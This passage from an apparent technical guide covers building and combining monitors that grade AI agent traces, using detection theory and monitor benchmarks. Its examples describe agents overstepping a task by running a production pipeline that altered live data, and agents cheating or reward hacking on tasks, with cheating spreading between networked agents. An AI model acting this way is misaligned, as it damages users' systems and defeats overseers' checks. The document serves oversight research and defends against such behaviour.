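Some models were consistently harsher than others. In one trace, an agent asked to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference severity was 8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but gave it a 2, because the fix was right and the pipeline had finished without errors. Claude Opus 4.8 gave it a 5, and GPT-5.5 gave it a 7. In another trace, an agent committed a website token that was public by design. The reference severity was 2, and the models'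 scores ranged from 1 (two Gemini models) to 8 (GPT-5.4 Nano).

The study measured accuracy in two ways. *Spearman rank correlation* measures how closely a monitor's ranking of traces by severity matches the reference ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. *Mean absolute error* is the average difference between the monitor's scores and the reference scores, in points on the scale. Opus 4.8 had the best rank correlation of any single model, 0.90, while GPT-5.5 had a mean absolute error of 0.90 points.

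Rank correlation is more relevant than absolute error for an auditor who converts scores to likelihood ratios by counting. A monitor that scored every trace two points too high would have a large absolute error, but counting would give its 9s the same likelihood ratio as another monitor's 7s. Counting can't correct a mistake about a particular trace, such as Sonnet 4.6's score of 2 for the production run.

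Even the rank correlation varied by up to about 0.15 between kinds of failure for the same model. Unauthorized deletions were the easiest to grade and ignored instructions were usually the hardest, so a designer with enough labelled traces should convert monitor outputs separately for each kind of failure.

Averaging the scores of different models worked better than running one model repeatedly. Repeated runs cancel a model's random variation but not its bias, while the biases of different models partly offset each other. The gain was modest for the strongest models. Adding GPT-5.5 to Opus 4.8 raised the rank correlation from 0.90 to 0.91, and adding a third model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised it to 0.92. These gains are upper bounds, because Apollo Research picked the best combinations using the same data it evaluated them on. The best combinations all used models from different companies, since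 models from the same company often make similar errors.

An auditor can treat the average of the models' scores as a single score and convert it to a likelihood ratio by counting. Unlike multiplying the models' separate likelihood ratios, this automatically allows for any overlap between the models.

Cheap models gained more from averaging, and two of them often beat a single run of an expensive one. These are the prices of the recommended options:

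| Monitor | Price per trace |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano | $0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 | $0.89 |

Grading a million traces would cost $40,000 with the cheapest option and $890,000 with the most expensive.

The study's main weakness is that its reference scores also came from language models. Apollo Research produced them with a more elaborate pipeline, which used several models, several rounds of review and information about the inserted failure. The researchers adjusted the pipeline until they agreed with 99 of 100 scores they checked by hand. But a monitor that shares the pipeline's biases would still look better than it is. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 had a rank correlation of 0.93 with each other, higher than any model had with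 the reference. Only 45 traces had a severity of 10, so the study also provides little evidence about how monitors grade the worst cases.

Apollo Research defends this kind of labelling in *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), arguing that the pipeline has a much easier job than a monitor because it knows about the inserted failure and can use far more computing power. The company also wants more tasks in which a program can check for certain whether the agent misbehaved. Efroni (2026) created such tasks for *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* by building detectable ways to cheat into an existing benchmark of coding and terminal tasks, so no person or model has to judge whether the agent cheated. These labels are more trustworthy, but they cover only the cheats that the designers built in.

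A follow-up, Apollo Research's *What makes a good monitoring prompt?* (2026), tested how the instructions affect scores, using three models and 1,094 traces. Removing the rubric increased the average absolute error by 0.08 points but hardly changed the ranking. Removing the instruction to reason step by step in writing increased the error by 0.25 points and lowered the rank correlation by 0.07. A small edit to a prompt can therefore shift the scores enough to make an old conversion wrong, even when the ranking hardly changes.

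Apollo Research promised results for binary verdicts, but they were not in the follow-up or, as of early August 2026, on the company's list of monitoring research, *AI Agent Monitoring*. The July study doesn't report detection or false-alarm rates either, so nobody can calculate likelihood ratios from it. Its case for scores over verdicts is still only an argument, with no measured comparison of the two on the same monitors.

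### Severity and probability

A severity score measures how much harm the suspected behaviour would do, while a likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence supports the suspicion. The agent certainly committed the public token, but the harm was trivial. An agent that makes an odd change to a security setting may well have an innocent reason, but could be carrying out serious sabotage. A monitor with only one scale might give both traces a 4, although the auditor would want to ignore the first and investigate the second.

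Most reported misbehaviour is mild. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users reported publicly. A language model classified 41% of them as negligible, 38% as minor, 17% as significant and 3% as severe. The reports are unverified, and users may not bother to report trivial incidents, but the figures suggest that a monitor that grades severity correctly will give low scores to a lot of real misbehaviour.

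The simplest solution is to ask the monitor for two numbers, one for how strong the evidence is and one for how bad the suspected act would be. The auditor can then combine the probability with the harm. If only severity scores are available, a designer can still convert them to likelihood ratios by counting, but has to define "bad" as a level of harm. For example, if the labels separate traces with at least significant harm from all others, a score of 7 has a likelihood ratio for significant harm.

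### Leaving base rates to the auditor

A monitor should report how strongly the evidence points to misbehaviour and leave out how common misbehaviour is, because that varies widely between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments. The cheating rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

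The table shows one monitor applied to four of the agents. The monitor has an 85% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, in line with METR's measurements, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 17.

| Agent | Cheating rate | Probability of cheating after a flag | Probability of cheating without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 12% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 60% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 80% | 3.5% |
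| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 97% | 21% |

An unflagged run by Gemini 3.8 Flash is more likely to involve cheating than a flagged run by GPT-6.2 Astra. This calculation assumes the monitor is equally good at catching every agent, and it uses cheating rates from a benchmark, which may be quite different in a company's own work. Even so, no single threshold on the monitor's score could be right for both agents.

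If monitors include the base rate in their reports, the auditor will count it more than once. Suppose two independent monitors both flag a run by GPT-6.2 Astra, and each reports a 12% probability of cheating. An auditor who multiplies the odds gets a probability of about 2%, so the second flag seems to make cheating less likely. The correct probability is 70%, because the low base rate should be counted only once.

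The auditor may also have information about the base rate that isn't available to a monitor reading one trace. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments in which AI agents could see each other's work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In such a network, a flag from the monitor above would mean a 26% probability of cheating if none of the agent's neighbours had cheated, and 93% if one had. Once the auditor discovers one cheat, flags on neighbouring agents are therefore much more likely to be correct.

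Converting a monitor's outputs by counting removes any base rate the monitor assumes, as long as that assumption stays the same. The assumption may change if the monitor can see which agent it is monitoring. A monitor that is more lenient towards agents with a good reputation would need a separate conversion for each agent, so it is probably better to hide the agent's name.

A change in the base rate doesn't affect the likelihood ratios, but a change in what good or bad traces look like does. When misbehaviour is rare, a sudden rise in the share of high scores gives an early warning. As with the fleet test, you can't tell from the scores alone whether misbehaviour or false alarms have increased, so someone has to read a sample of the high-scoring traces.

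### Reading the whole score distribution

A language model that gives a score also assigns a probability to every other score it could have given. A monitor usually reports only the most likely score. Suppose one model puts 60% on a score of 3 and 40% on 2, while another puts 60% on 3 and 40% on 9. Both report a 3, but their probability-weighted averages are 2.6 and 5.4. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason a model's scores can contradict its own comparisons.

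*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the average with the most likely answer on two benchmarks where language models judge the quality of text. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases, partly because it breaks ties. When GPT-4o scored two responses on a nine-point scale without reasoning first, its most likely scores for the two were equal 17% of the time. In those ties, the average picked the better response 72% of the time.

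Written reasoning removes much of this benefit, because a model that has reasoned its way to an answer puts nearly all the probability on that answer. In most of the scoring tests by Wang and colleagues, judges whose scores were averaged did better without written reasoning. But Apollo Research found that removing the reasoning hurt monitors more than any other single change to the prompt. Monitors have a very different task, finding a failure somewhere in a long coding session, and Apollo Research looked only at the final score. For long traces, it seems safer to keep the reasoning and test whether the distribution adds anything.

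A designer can also combine the distributions of several models before reducing them to a single number. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) did this with six small models, using weights that change from one example to the next. Its rank correlation with human ratings averaged 0.383 over ten test conditions, compared with 0.304 when all six models had equal weight. The best single model in each condition averaged 0.341, and the improvement over that was not statistically significant until the researchers added six more conditions. The method multiplies probabilities, so one model that gives the correct score almost no probability can spoil the result.

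All these experiments except Apollo Research's concern text quality, so their gains may not carry over to detecting misbehaviour. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities. A distribution over scores still isn't a likelihood ratio, because the 40% a model might assign to a score of 9 isn't the probability of anything in the world. The designer therefore has to convert the average score by counting, as with any other score.

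### Learning what to send from examples

The methods so far take the monitor's scale as fixed and estimate only what it means. A designer could also use labelled traces to choose the scale itself, meaning the quantizer that maps what each monitor saw to a short message. The classical theory needs the exact probabilities for this, and Chamberland and Veeravalli warn that its solutions are not robust when those probabilities are wrong. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, in *Decentralized Detection and Classification using Kernel Method*, developed an alternative that needs only labelled examples. It searches for the combination of quantizers and fusion rule that does best on those examples.

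Counting errors directly makes this search very hard, so the computer minimizes a smoother penalty instead. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009) proved in *On surrogate loss functions and f-divergences* that many common penalties lead to the best fusion rule when the quantizers are fixed, but that most of them, including the *logistic loss* used in logistic regression, can fail when the quantizers are learned too. The *hinge loss* works in both cases.

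The proof compares the lowest loss that each quantizer can achieve. Let μ(z) be the probability that a trace is bad and the auditor receives message z, and π(z) the probability that it is good and the auditor receives z. The lowest possible probability of error is the sum, over all messages, of the smaller of μ(z) and π(z). The lowest possible hinge loss is twice that sum, so the quantizer with the lowest hinge loss also has the lowest probability of error. The lowest logistic loss is a different function of μ and π, and can rank quantizers in a different order.

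Suppose half the traces are bad. Quantizer A flags 30% of the bad traces and none of the good ones. Quantizer B flags 67% of the bad traces and 33% of the good ones.

| | Probability of error | Lowest hinge loss | Lowest logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantizer A | 35% | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Quantizer B | 33% | 0.66 | 0.63 |

The hinge loss correctly favours B, while the logistic loss favours A. This isn't an argument against using logistic regression to convert scores, because the scale is already fixed by then.

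An auditor of AI agents may still do better with A than with B. If 1 trace in 1,000 is bad and the auditor needs a likelihood ratio of 20 to investigate, a flag from B, with a ratio of 2, is too weak to justify an investigation, while A still catches 30% of the bad traces with no false alarms. The theorem guarantees the fewest errors only at the base rate of the training sample. To build a quantizer for rare misbehaviour, a designer has to weight the examples to reflect the real base rate and the harm of each kind of error.

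The guarantee also needs a lot of data. The theorem limits how much worse the learned system can be than the best one, and one term in that limit depends only on the number of examples. With 1,000 labelled traces and 95% confidence, that term alone is at least 17 percentage points of error, and reducing it to 1.7 takes 100,000 traces. Actual results may be much better than this worst case, but a company with 50 known bad traces should probably keep a simple scale and focus on converting the scores.

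Later work removes some of the other restrictions. *Multiclass Classification, Information, Divergence, and Surrogate Risk* (2016) extends the theory to more than two classes, which an auditor would need to tell sabotage from credential theft. Guo, Raj and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Decentralized Detection and Sparse Sensor Selection*, point out that quantizers learned from one batch of data can perform badly when conditions change. Their method updates the quantizers, the fusion rule and the weight of each sensor with every new example, and can switch off the least useful sensors. They tested it on artificial data and a classic set of flower measurements, both far simpler than agents' traces. The method also needs the correct label for each new example, which for an agent's trace usually means paying someone to investigate.

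## Setting thresholds and combining verdicts

After converting scores to likelihood ratios, a team still has to choose the ratio at which a monitor flags a trace and decide what the auditor should do when only some monitors flag it. Decentralized detection theory answers both questions. The general results below are theorems that assume conditional independence and known probabilities, and the error rates are calculated from models. The supporting experiments used simulated sensors, so they are at best indirect evidence about AI monitors.

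### Why thresholds are enough

A monitor sees much more than a likelihood ratio, so its best rule for choosing a message could in principle depend on all sorts of details in the trace. Tenney and Sandell showed in 1981 that, for two sensors with two messages each, it depends only on the ratio. Tsitsiklis proves the general version by looking at one monitor at a time:

1. Fix the rules of the auditor and all the other monitors. What happens after our monitor sends message d also depends on the other monitors' messages, so average over them. This gives two numbers for each message: G(d), the expected loss from sending d if the trace is good, and B(d), the expected loss if it is bad.
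2. Under conditional independence, what our monitor saw tells us nothing about the other messages once we know whether the trace is good or bad. G(d) and B(d) are therefore the same whatever the monitor saw. (Without independence this step fails, and the best rule may not use thresholds at all.)
3. After seeing evidence y, the monitor should send the message with the lowest value of P(good | y) × G(d) + P(bad | y) × B(d).
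4. Dividing by P(good | y) doesn't change which message is best. By Bayes' rule, the result is

G(d) + L × prior odds × B(d)

Here L is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and y enters the formula only through L. For each message, the formula is a straight line in L, and the monitor should send the message whose line is lowest. If a line is lowest at two values of L, it is also lowest everywhere between them, so each message covers a single interval of likelihood ratios. D messages therefore need D − 1 thresholds, which means two messages need one.

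Here is an example with three messages. As before, 1 trace in 1,000 is bad, a wasted investigation counts as a loss of 1, and a miss counts as a loss of 50. The percentages are invented and already account for what the other monitors might report.

| Message | Chance of an investigation if the trace is good | Chance of an investigation if it is bad | Expected loss, up to a common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
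| Low | 1% | 10% | 0.01 + 0.045 L |
| Medium | 20% | 60% | 0.20 + 0.020 L |
| High | 95% | 99% | 0.95 + 0.0005 L |

The lines for "low" and "medium" cross at a likelihood ratio of 7.6, and those for "medium" and "high" cross at about 38. The monitor should send "low" below 7.6, "high" above 38 and "medium" in between. A ten-point score works the same way, with nine thresholds. If a monitor's raw score always rises with the likelihood ratio, the designer can set the thresholds on the raw score, but still needs the likelihood ratios to choose them.

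Other rules can sometimes do equally well. For instance, if the auditor always ignores a monitor, what that monitor sends makes no difference. But Tsitsiklis proves that an optimal system for minimizing the probability of error either uses thresholds or gives some monitor more messages than it needs. If two scores have the same effect on the auditor's decisions, the designer can merge them.

### Why monitors can't set their thresholds alone

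For verdicts, the point where the two lines cross has a simple form. A flag makes a difference only when it is *decisive*, meaning that the auditor would investigate with it and not without it. This gives

threshold = threshold for a monitor working alone × P(decisive | good) / P(decisive | bad)

In the example, a monitor working alone should flag traces with a ratio above 20. Suppose a second monitor flags 60% of bad traces and 20% of good ones. If the auditor investigates only when both monitors flag, the first monitor's flag changes the outcome only when the second also flags. Multiplying the threshold by the correction, 0.2/0.6, lowers it to 6.7. If the auditor investigates when either monitor flags, the first monitor's flag changes the outcome only when the second does not flag. The correction is then 0.8/0.4, which raises the threshold to 40.

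So the first monitor should flag a trace with a ratio of 10 in one system but not in the other. The first monitor's threshold also becomes wrong whenever someone changes the second monitor's threshold. A team that tunes its monitor in isolation will usually choose a threshold that is wrong for the whole system.

In the running example, where good and bad traces are equally likely, adding a second monitor doesn't help the auditor if each monitor reports its own best guess. A single monitor's best guess is to flag a trace when x is above ½, which is wrong 30.9% of the time. With two such monitors, the auditor is still wrong 30.9% of the time at best. When the monitors agree, the auditor follows them, and when they disagree, their reports cancel out and it can only guess at random.

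If both monitors instead lower their thresholds to about 0 and the auditor acts only when both flag, the probability of error falls to 27.1%. A monitor now flags some traces that have only a 38% probability of being bad, but two flags together are much stronger evidence than one. Raising both thresholds to about 1 and acting when either monitor flags works equally well.

When each monitor reports its own best guess, a larger group can lose even more accuracy. Duan, Yang and Scharf, in *Optimal Local Detection for Sensor Fusion by Large Deviation Analysis*, modelled radio receivers that measure the energy on a channel to detect whether somebody is transmitting. At one of the signal strengths they studied, 15 decibels above the noise, an individual receiver makes the fewest errors with a threshold of about 3.6, but the best common threshold for a large group is about twice that. With ten receivers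 and equal priors, their formulas give a group error probability of about 6 in 100,000 with the lower threshold and about 1 in 100,000 with the higher one.

In *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors*, Tsitsiklis constructs a case with a limit on one kind of error, where the other kind falls more slowly as sensors are added if each sensor reports its best guess. This slowdown has no general limit, so the auditor might need ten or a thousand times as many sensors to do equally well.

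### Identical monitors with different thresholds

If two monitors are equally good and independent, it seems obvious that they should use the same threshold. The same paper by Tsitsiklis has a small counterexample. In terms of monitors, suppose each one finds no sign of misbehaviour, an ambiguous sign or a clear sign:

| Evidence | Good trace | Bad trace |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 80% | 33.3% |
| Ambiguous sign | 20% | 33.3% |
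| Clear sign | 0% | 33.3% |

Good and bad traces are equally likely. A monitor can flag only clear signs (a strict threshold) or ambiguous ones as well (a loose threshold). In every case, the auditor does best by acting on any flag.

| Thresholds | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both loose | 88.9% | 36% | 23.6% |
| Both strict | 55.6% | 0% | 22.2% |
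| One loose, one strict | 77.8% | 20% | 21.1% |

If two monitors are both strict, loosening one raises the detection rate by 22 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 20, which is just worth it. Loosening the other as well adds 16 points of false alarms but only 11 points of detection, because the monitors then often catch the same traces.

The best pair of equal thresholds is only 1.1 percentage points worse here, and such a small loss seems to be typical. Tsitsiklis reports that numerical experiments with two hypotheses often showed little or no loss from using identical rules. With two hypotheses and a large group of identical, independent monitors, the auditor's probability of error falls exponentially as monitors are added, and a common threshold provably achieves the best possible rate. This result doesn't guarantee that equal thresholds are exactly optimal for any particular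 number of monitors.

Equal thresholds also make the calculations much easier. To find the error rate of 20 monitors with different thresholds, the designer may have to add up the probabilities of about a million combinations of flags. If the monitors are identical and share a threshold, only the number of flags matters, so there are 21 cases.

Duan and colleagues point out that as the number of detectors grows very large, the best common threshold stops depending on that number or on the prior odds. A company with that many monitors could add more without resetting the threshold. But with a handful of monitors and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the prior odds still matter a great deal.

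### Weighing one monitor's verdict against another's

Suppose the thresholds are set and the verdicts have arrived. Tenney and Sandell had not worked out how to combine them, and Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, supplied the rule. The auditor starts with the logarithm of the prior odds, and then

- adds ln(detection rate / false-alarm rate) for each monitor that flags the trace
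- adds ln((1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)), a negative number, for each monitor that is silent.

The total is the logarithm of the posterior odds, and the auditor acts if it exceeds a threshold set by the relative harm of the two errors. This method applies Bayes' rule to the verdicts, so it is optimal for any set of independent monitors with known error rates, even if their thresholds are badly chosen. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) describes it as a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the quality of each sensor's decisions.

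The weights of good and poor monitors can be very different:

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | A flag adds | Silence adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | −2.3 |
| Weak | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | −0.7 |

Suppose one strong monitor and four weak ones read every trace. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the auditor starts at −6.9. If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a wasted investigation, the auditor should investigate when the total is above −3.9. These are some of the possible outcomes:

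| Verdicts | Total | Probability that the trace is bad | Investigate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five flag | 2.0 | 88% | Yes |
| The strong monitor and one weak monitor flag | −3.4 | 3.3% | Yes |
| Only the strong monitor flags | −5.2 | 0.6% | No |
| Only the four weak monitors flag | −4.8 | 0.8% | No |

The rule amounts to investigating a trace when the strong monitor and at least one weak monitor flag it. The next table compares it with simpler rules on 100,000 traces, 100 of them bad. The loss is 1 for each wasted investigation and 50 for each bad trace missed.

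| Rule | Bad traces found | Good traces investigated | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair and Varshney's rule | 88 | 590 | 1,205 |
| Follow the strong monitor alone | 90 | 999 | 1,499 |
| Majority vote | 79 | 2,871 | 3,940 |
| Any flag counts | 99.7 | 59,390 | 59,403 |

Majority voting does worse than ignoring the four weak monitors. It lets three weak monitors outvote the strong one, and about 94% of its false alarms are on traces the strong monitor did not flag. Investigating every trace that any monitor flags finds nearly all the bad ones, but that means investigating 59% of all traffic.

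If a miss were 500 times as harmful as a wasted investigation, the weights would stay the same, but the auditor should investigate every trace that the strong monitor flags, and also every trace that all four weak monitors flag even if the strong monitor does not.

The rule requires every monitor's detection and false-alarm rates. Counting verdicts on labelled traces gives estimates of these, as it does for scores. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* proposes doing without labels by judging each detector against the combined decision of all the others. The method classifies these combined decisions as reliable or unreliable. It could save a company a lot of labelling, but if all the monitors miss the same kind of sabotage, their combined decision will miss it too, and every monitor will look better than it is.

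The weights also assume that the verdicts are independent. *Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* generalizes the rule to correlated verdicts, but the auditor must then know the correlations as well.

### Counting flags from identical monitors

If all N monitors have the same error rates, every flag has the same weight and so does every silence. When k of them flag a trace, the evidence adds up to

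k × ln(detection rate / false-alarm rate) + (N − k) × ln((1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate))

As long as the detection rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, this total rises with k. The auditor therefore only has to count the flags and act when there are enough of them, which is called a *k-out-of-N rule*. "Any flag counts" is the case where k is 1, and a unanimous vote is the case where k is N. Setting the evidence equal to the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio, ln T, and solving for k gives the number of flags the auditor needs:

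k ≥ [ln T + N × ln((1 − F) / (1 − D))] / ln[D(1 − F) / (F(1 − D))]

D is the detection rate here and F is the false-alarm rate.

*Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) gives an example with four sensors, each with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. Requiring at least two sensors to flag a target raises the detection rate to 99.95% and lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.4%.

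Two flags aren't enough for an auditor who needs a likelihood ratio of 20. Each flag from such a monitor multiplies the odds by 19 and each non-flag divides them by 19, so two of each leave the odds unchanged at 1 to 999. Three flags and one non-flag give a ratio of 361. Requiring three flags lowers the detection rate to 98.6% but cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.05%. In 100,000 traces, the auditor misses one or two more bad traces and avoids about 1,350 wasted investigations. The two-flag rule would be better only if a miss were at least 1,000 times as harmful as a wasted investigation.

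The required number of flags should normally grow with the number of monitors. Viswanathan and Aalo (1989), in *On counting rules in distributed detection*, found that if this number stays fixed as sensors are added, the probability of error doesn't fall to zero unless the distributions of the evidence meet certain conditions. If the monitors' thresholds also stay the same, false alarms become more likely as monitors are added. With 100 independent monitors that each flag 1% of good traces, 63% of good traces get at least one flag.

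Auditors can also count flags from monitors that aren't equally good, although this is no longer optimal in general. *Performance Analysis of Distributed Detection in a Random Sensor Field* (Niu and Varshney, 2008) analysed counting for randomly scattered sensors, where the signal each one receives depends on its distance from the target. An auditor without reliable error rates for individual monitors might fall back on counting. But the majority vote in the previous example was also a count, and it caused more than three times as much harm as the weighted rule.

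### Improving one monitor at a time

The best thresholds and the best fusion rule depend on each other, so the designer has to find them together. In theory, the designer could find the best thresholds for every possible rule and compare the results, but the number of rules grows quickly with the number of monitors. Even if the designer considers only sensible rules, in which an extra flag never makes the auditor less likely to act, Viswanathan and Varshney's figures imply 168 rules for four monitors and 7,581 for five.

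The usual method is *person-by-person optimization*, which improves one rule at a time:

1. Choose starting thresholds for all the monitors.
2. Find the auditor's best fusion rule for these thresholds, using Chair and Varshney's formula.
3. Pick a monitor and calculate how likely its flag is to be decisive for good traces and for bad ones. Use these probabilities to reset its threshold.
4. Do the same for each of the other monitors in turn.
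5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the expected loss no longer falls.

If the two monitors in the running example start from their own best guesses and the auditor acts only when both flag, the probability of error is 30.9%. Resetting the first monitor's threshold lowers it to 28.3%, then resetting the second's lowers it to 27.4%, and resetting the first again lowers it to 27.2%, close to the final 27.1%.

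No step can increase the expected loss, because each one picks the best available rule while everything else stays fixed. The loss therefore converges. According to Tsitsiklis, this usually takes a reasonably small number of rounds, but nobody has proved that the thresholds themselves converge or that the result is the best possible.

Depending on where it starts, the method can get stuck at a solution that can be improved only by changing several rules at once. Suppose that 1 trace in 5 is bad in the two-monitor example, and the aim is still to minimize errors. If the auditor acts on any flag, the best threshold for both monitors is about 2.03, and the probability of error is 17.8%. With these thresholds, acting on any flag is also the auditor's best rule, so changing one rule alone doesn't reduce errors. But if the auditor required two flags and both monitors' thresholds were lowered to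 about 0.85, the probability of error would be 16.9%.

An even simpler trap arises when a monitor never flags anything. The auditor ignores it because it provides no information, and as long as the auditor ignores it, changing the monitor alone has no effect.

Duan and colleagues mapped the probability of error for 20 detectors with a common threshold and found four combinations of local threshold and fusion rule that no small change could improve. They note that the number of such traps grows with the number of detectors.

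A designer can reduce the risk by running the method from several starting points and keeping the best result. If the monitors are similar, it may be easier to give them all the same threshold and try every reasonable value. In Duan and colleagues' model, errors fall as detectors are added, at a rate that depends on the threshold. That rate has only one peak, so even a simple search finds the best threshold for a large group.

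In numerical experiments described by Tsitsiklis, moderate changes to the thresholds had little effect on the expected loss. In the two-monitor example with equal priors, moving both thresholds by 0.1 standard deviations from their best value raises the probability of error from 27.1% to 27.3%, and moving them by 0.3 raises it to 28.4%. This is reassuring for AI monitors, because a likelihood ratio estimated from a few dozen bad traces can easily be off by a factor of two. Threshold mistakes may do more harm when misbehaviour is rare, because a small rise in the false-alarm rate then means many more wasted investigations for each bad trace found.

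### Working under a cap on false alarms

All the rules so far require the prior odds and the relative harm of the two errors. An auditor who can't estimate these can use the Neyman-Pearson approach and cap the false-alarm rate instead. The cap might depend on how many traces reviewers can read. Tsitsiklis proves that likelihood-ratio thresholds are still optimal for independent monitors under such a cap, but the auditor or the monitors may have to make some decisions at random.

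Randomizing can't help when the aim is to minimize expected loss. A system that chooses at random between two designs has an expected loss between theirs, so it can't do better than the better design. Randomizing can help when the false-alarm rate is capped, because discrete reports offer only a few false-alarm rates to choose from.

The monitor in the earlier conversion table, for example, gave a 9 or 10 to 0.4% of good traces and 24% of bad ones. It gave a 7 or 8 to another 1.6% of good traces and 30% of bad ones. If the cap on false alarms is 1%, flagging only the 9s and 10s uses less than half of it, while flagging everything from 7 upwards exceeds it, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. Flagging all the 9s and 10s and a random 37.5% of the 7s and 8s gives a false-alarm rate of exactly 1% and raises the detection rate from 24% to 35%.

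An auditor counting flags has the same difficulty. Four of the weak monitors described above have a joint false-alarm rate of 2.7% if the auditor requires three flags and 18% if it requires two. To reach a 5% cap on false alarms, the auditor can investigate every trace with at least three flags and a random 15% of those with exactly two. This raises the detection rate from 48% to 53%.

Thomopoulos and colleagues use this method to prove that three or more identical, independent sensors beat one if each detects more than half of the targets and has a false-alarm rate below one half. The auditor can then match a single sensor's false-alarm rate and detect more targets. With three sensors that each have a 95% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, it detects 99.5% of targets. Two sensors with fixed error rates can't improve on one in this way, because the auditor has to act on half of the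 split verdicts to match the false-alarm rate, and its detection rate then also equals that of one sensor.

Choosing at random between traces makes little sense when better evidence is available. An auditor with the underlying scores could rank the traces with two flags and investigate the most suspicious. If the likelihood ratio varies continuously, ties have zero probability, so a monitor gains nothing by randomizing its own verdicts.

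In some systems, though, the monitors and the auditor can still gain by using a shared random number, such as one tied to each trace, to switch together between two designs. One design might use loose thresholds and require two flags, while the other uses strict thresholds and acts on any flag. If each monitor chose at random on its own, one would sometimes be strict while the other was loose. The gain from switching together may be very small. In the two-monitor running example, the two designs are equally good at a false-alarm rate of 27%, and mixing them with a shared random number raises the detection rate at that point by about 0.05 percentage points.

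A cap also makes the thresholds harder to find. Once the system is exactly at its cap, a change to one monitor's threshold alters the overall false-alarm rate, so a search that adjusts one threshold at a time can't move. The designer can get around this by giving false alarms a price and minimizing

price × false-alarm rate − detection rate

This is the earlier problem of minimizing expected loss, so the same method applies. The designer can repeat it with different penalties for false alarms, plot the resulting detection rates against the false-alarm rates, and choose the highest detection rate within the cap.

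Early work assumed that for any cap, some penalty on false alarms would lead to the best system. Viswanathan and Varshney explain that this fails if the true curve has a dent, because designs inside the dent aren't the best at any penalty. Tsitsiklis shows that a shared coin solves this problem too. If the cap falls in a dent, the designer can use the coin to mix the two designs at the dent's edges in the proportion that exactly meets the cap. No other system with the same false-alarm rate detects more, even with a shared coin.

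## Measuring what verdicts and coarse scores lose

Even with the best thresholds and the best fusion rule, an auditor who receives verdicts has less evidence than one who receives exact scores. Error rates measure this difference for a particular number of monitors, but a designer also needs a measure per monitor that doesn't depend on how many there are. Information theory provides two. Their general properties have been proved, but the percentages below are calculated from models, mostly the running example of two bell curves one standard deviation apart. Nobody appears to have published the same measurements for real AI monitors.

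### Chernoff information and divergence

*Chernoff information* measures how fast the auditor's probability of error falls as monitors are added. Take any combination of messages and write a for its probability if the trace is good and b for its probability if the trace is bad. An auditor who always picks the likelier answer errs in proportion to the smaller of the two. The smaller of two numbers is never more than aˢ × b¹⁻ˢ, for any s between 0 and 1. With N identical, independent monitors, adding this up over all combinations gives

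error ≤ [ Σ P(z | good)ˢ × P(z | bad)¹⁻ˢ ]ᴺ

where the sum runs over the messages z that one monitor can send. The Chernoff information C is minus the natural logarithm of the smallest value the bracket can take as s varies. The error is therefore at most e^(−NC), and no fusion rule can make it fall at a faster exponential rate. The unit is the *nat*, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms.

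In the running example, exact scores carry 0.125 nats of evidence per monitor, the squared gap between the curves divided by 8. Verdicts with a threshold of ½ carry −ln(2 × √(0.691 × 0.309)), or 0.079 nats, which is 63% as much. For a large group, cutting the error tenfold takes about 18 more monitors if they send scores and 29 if they send verdicts.

The other measure is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*:

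D = Σ P(z | good) × ln [ P(z | good) / P(z | bad) ]

The divergence D is the average evidence of innocence that one message provides when the trace is good. If the auditor caps the false-alarm rate, the share of bad traces missed falls roughly like e^(−ND), where N is the number of messages, by Stein's lemma. In the running example, exact scores have a divergence of 0.5 nats and the best verdicts have 0.319 nats, 64% as much.

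The threshold for those verdicts is about 0.2, so each monitor flags 42% of good traces. In a large group, the auditor can still limit false alarms by requiring many flags, and when a monitor that flags so often doesn't flag a trace, that is strong evidence that the trace is good. Keshtkarjahromi, Ansari and Khokhar (2012), in *Energy Efficient Decentralized Detection Based on Bit-optimal Multi-hop Transmission*, found a similar shift for curves two standard deviations apart. Their best threshold lies 0.6 standard deviations from the midpoint, towards the good traces, and keeps 64% of the divergence, compared with 57% for a threshold at the midpoint.

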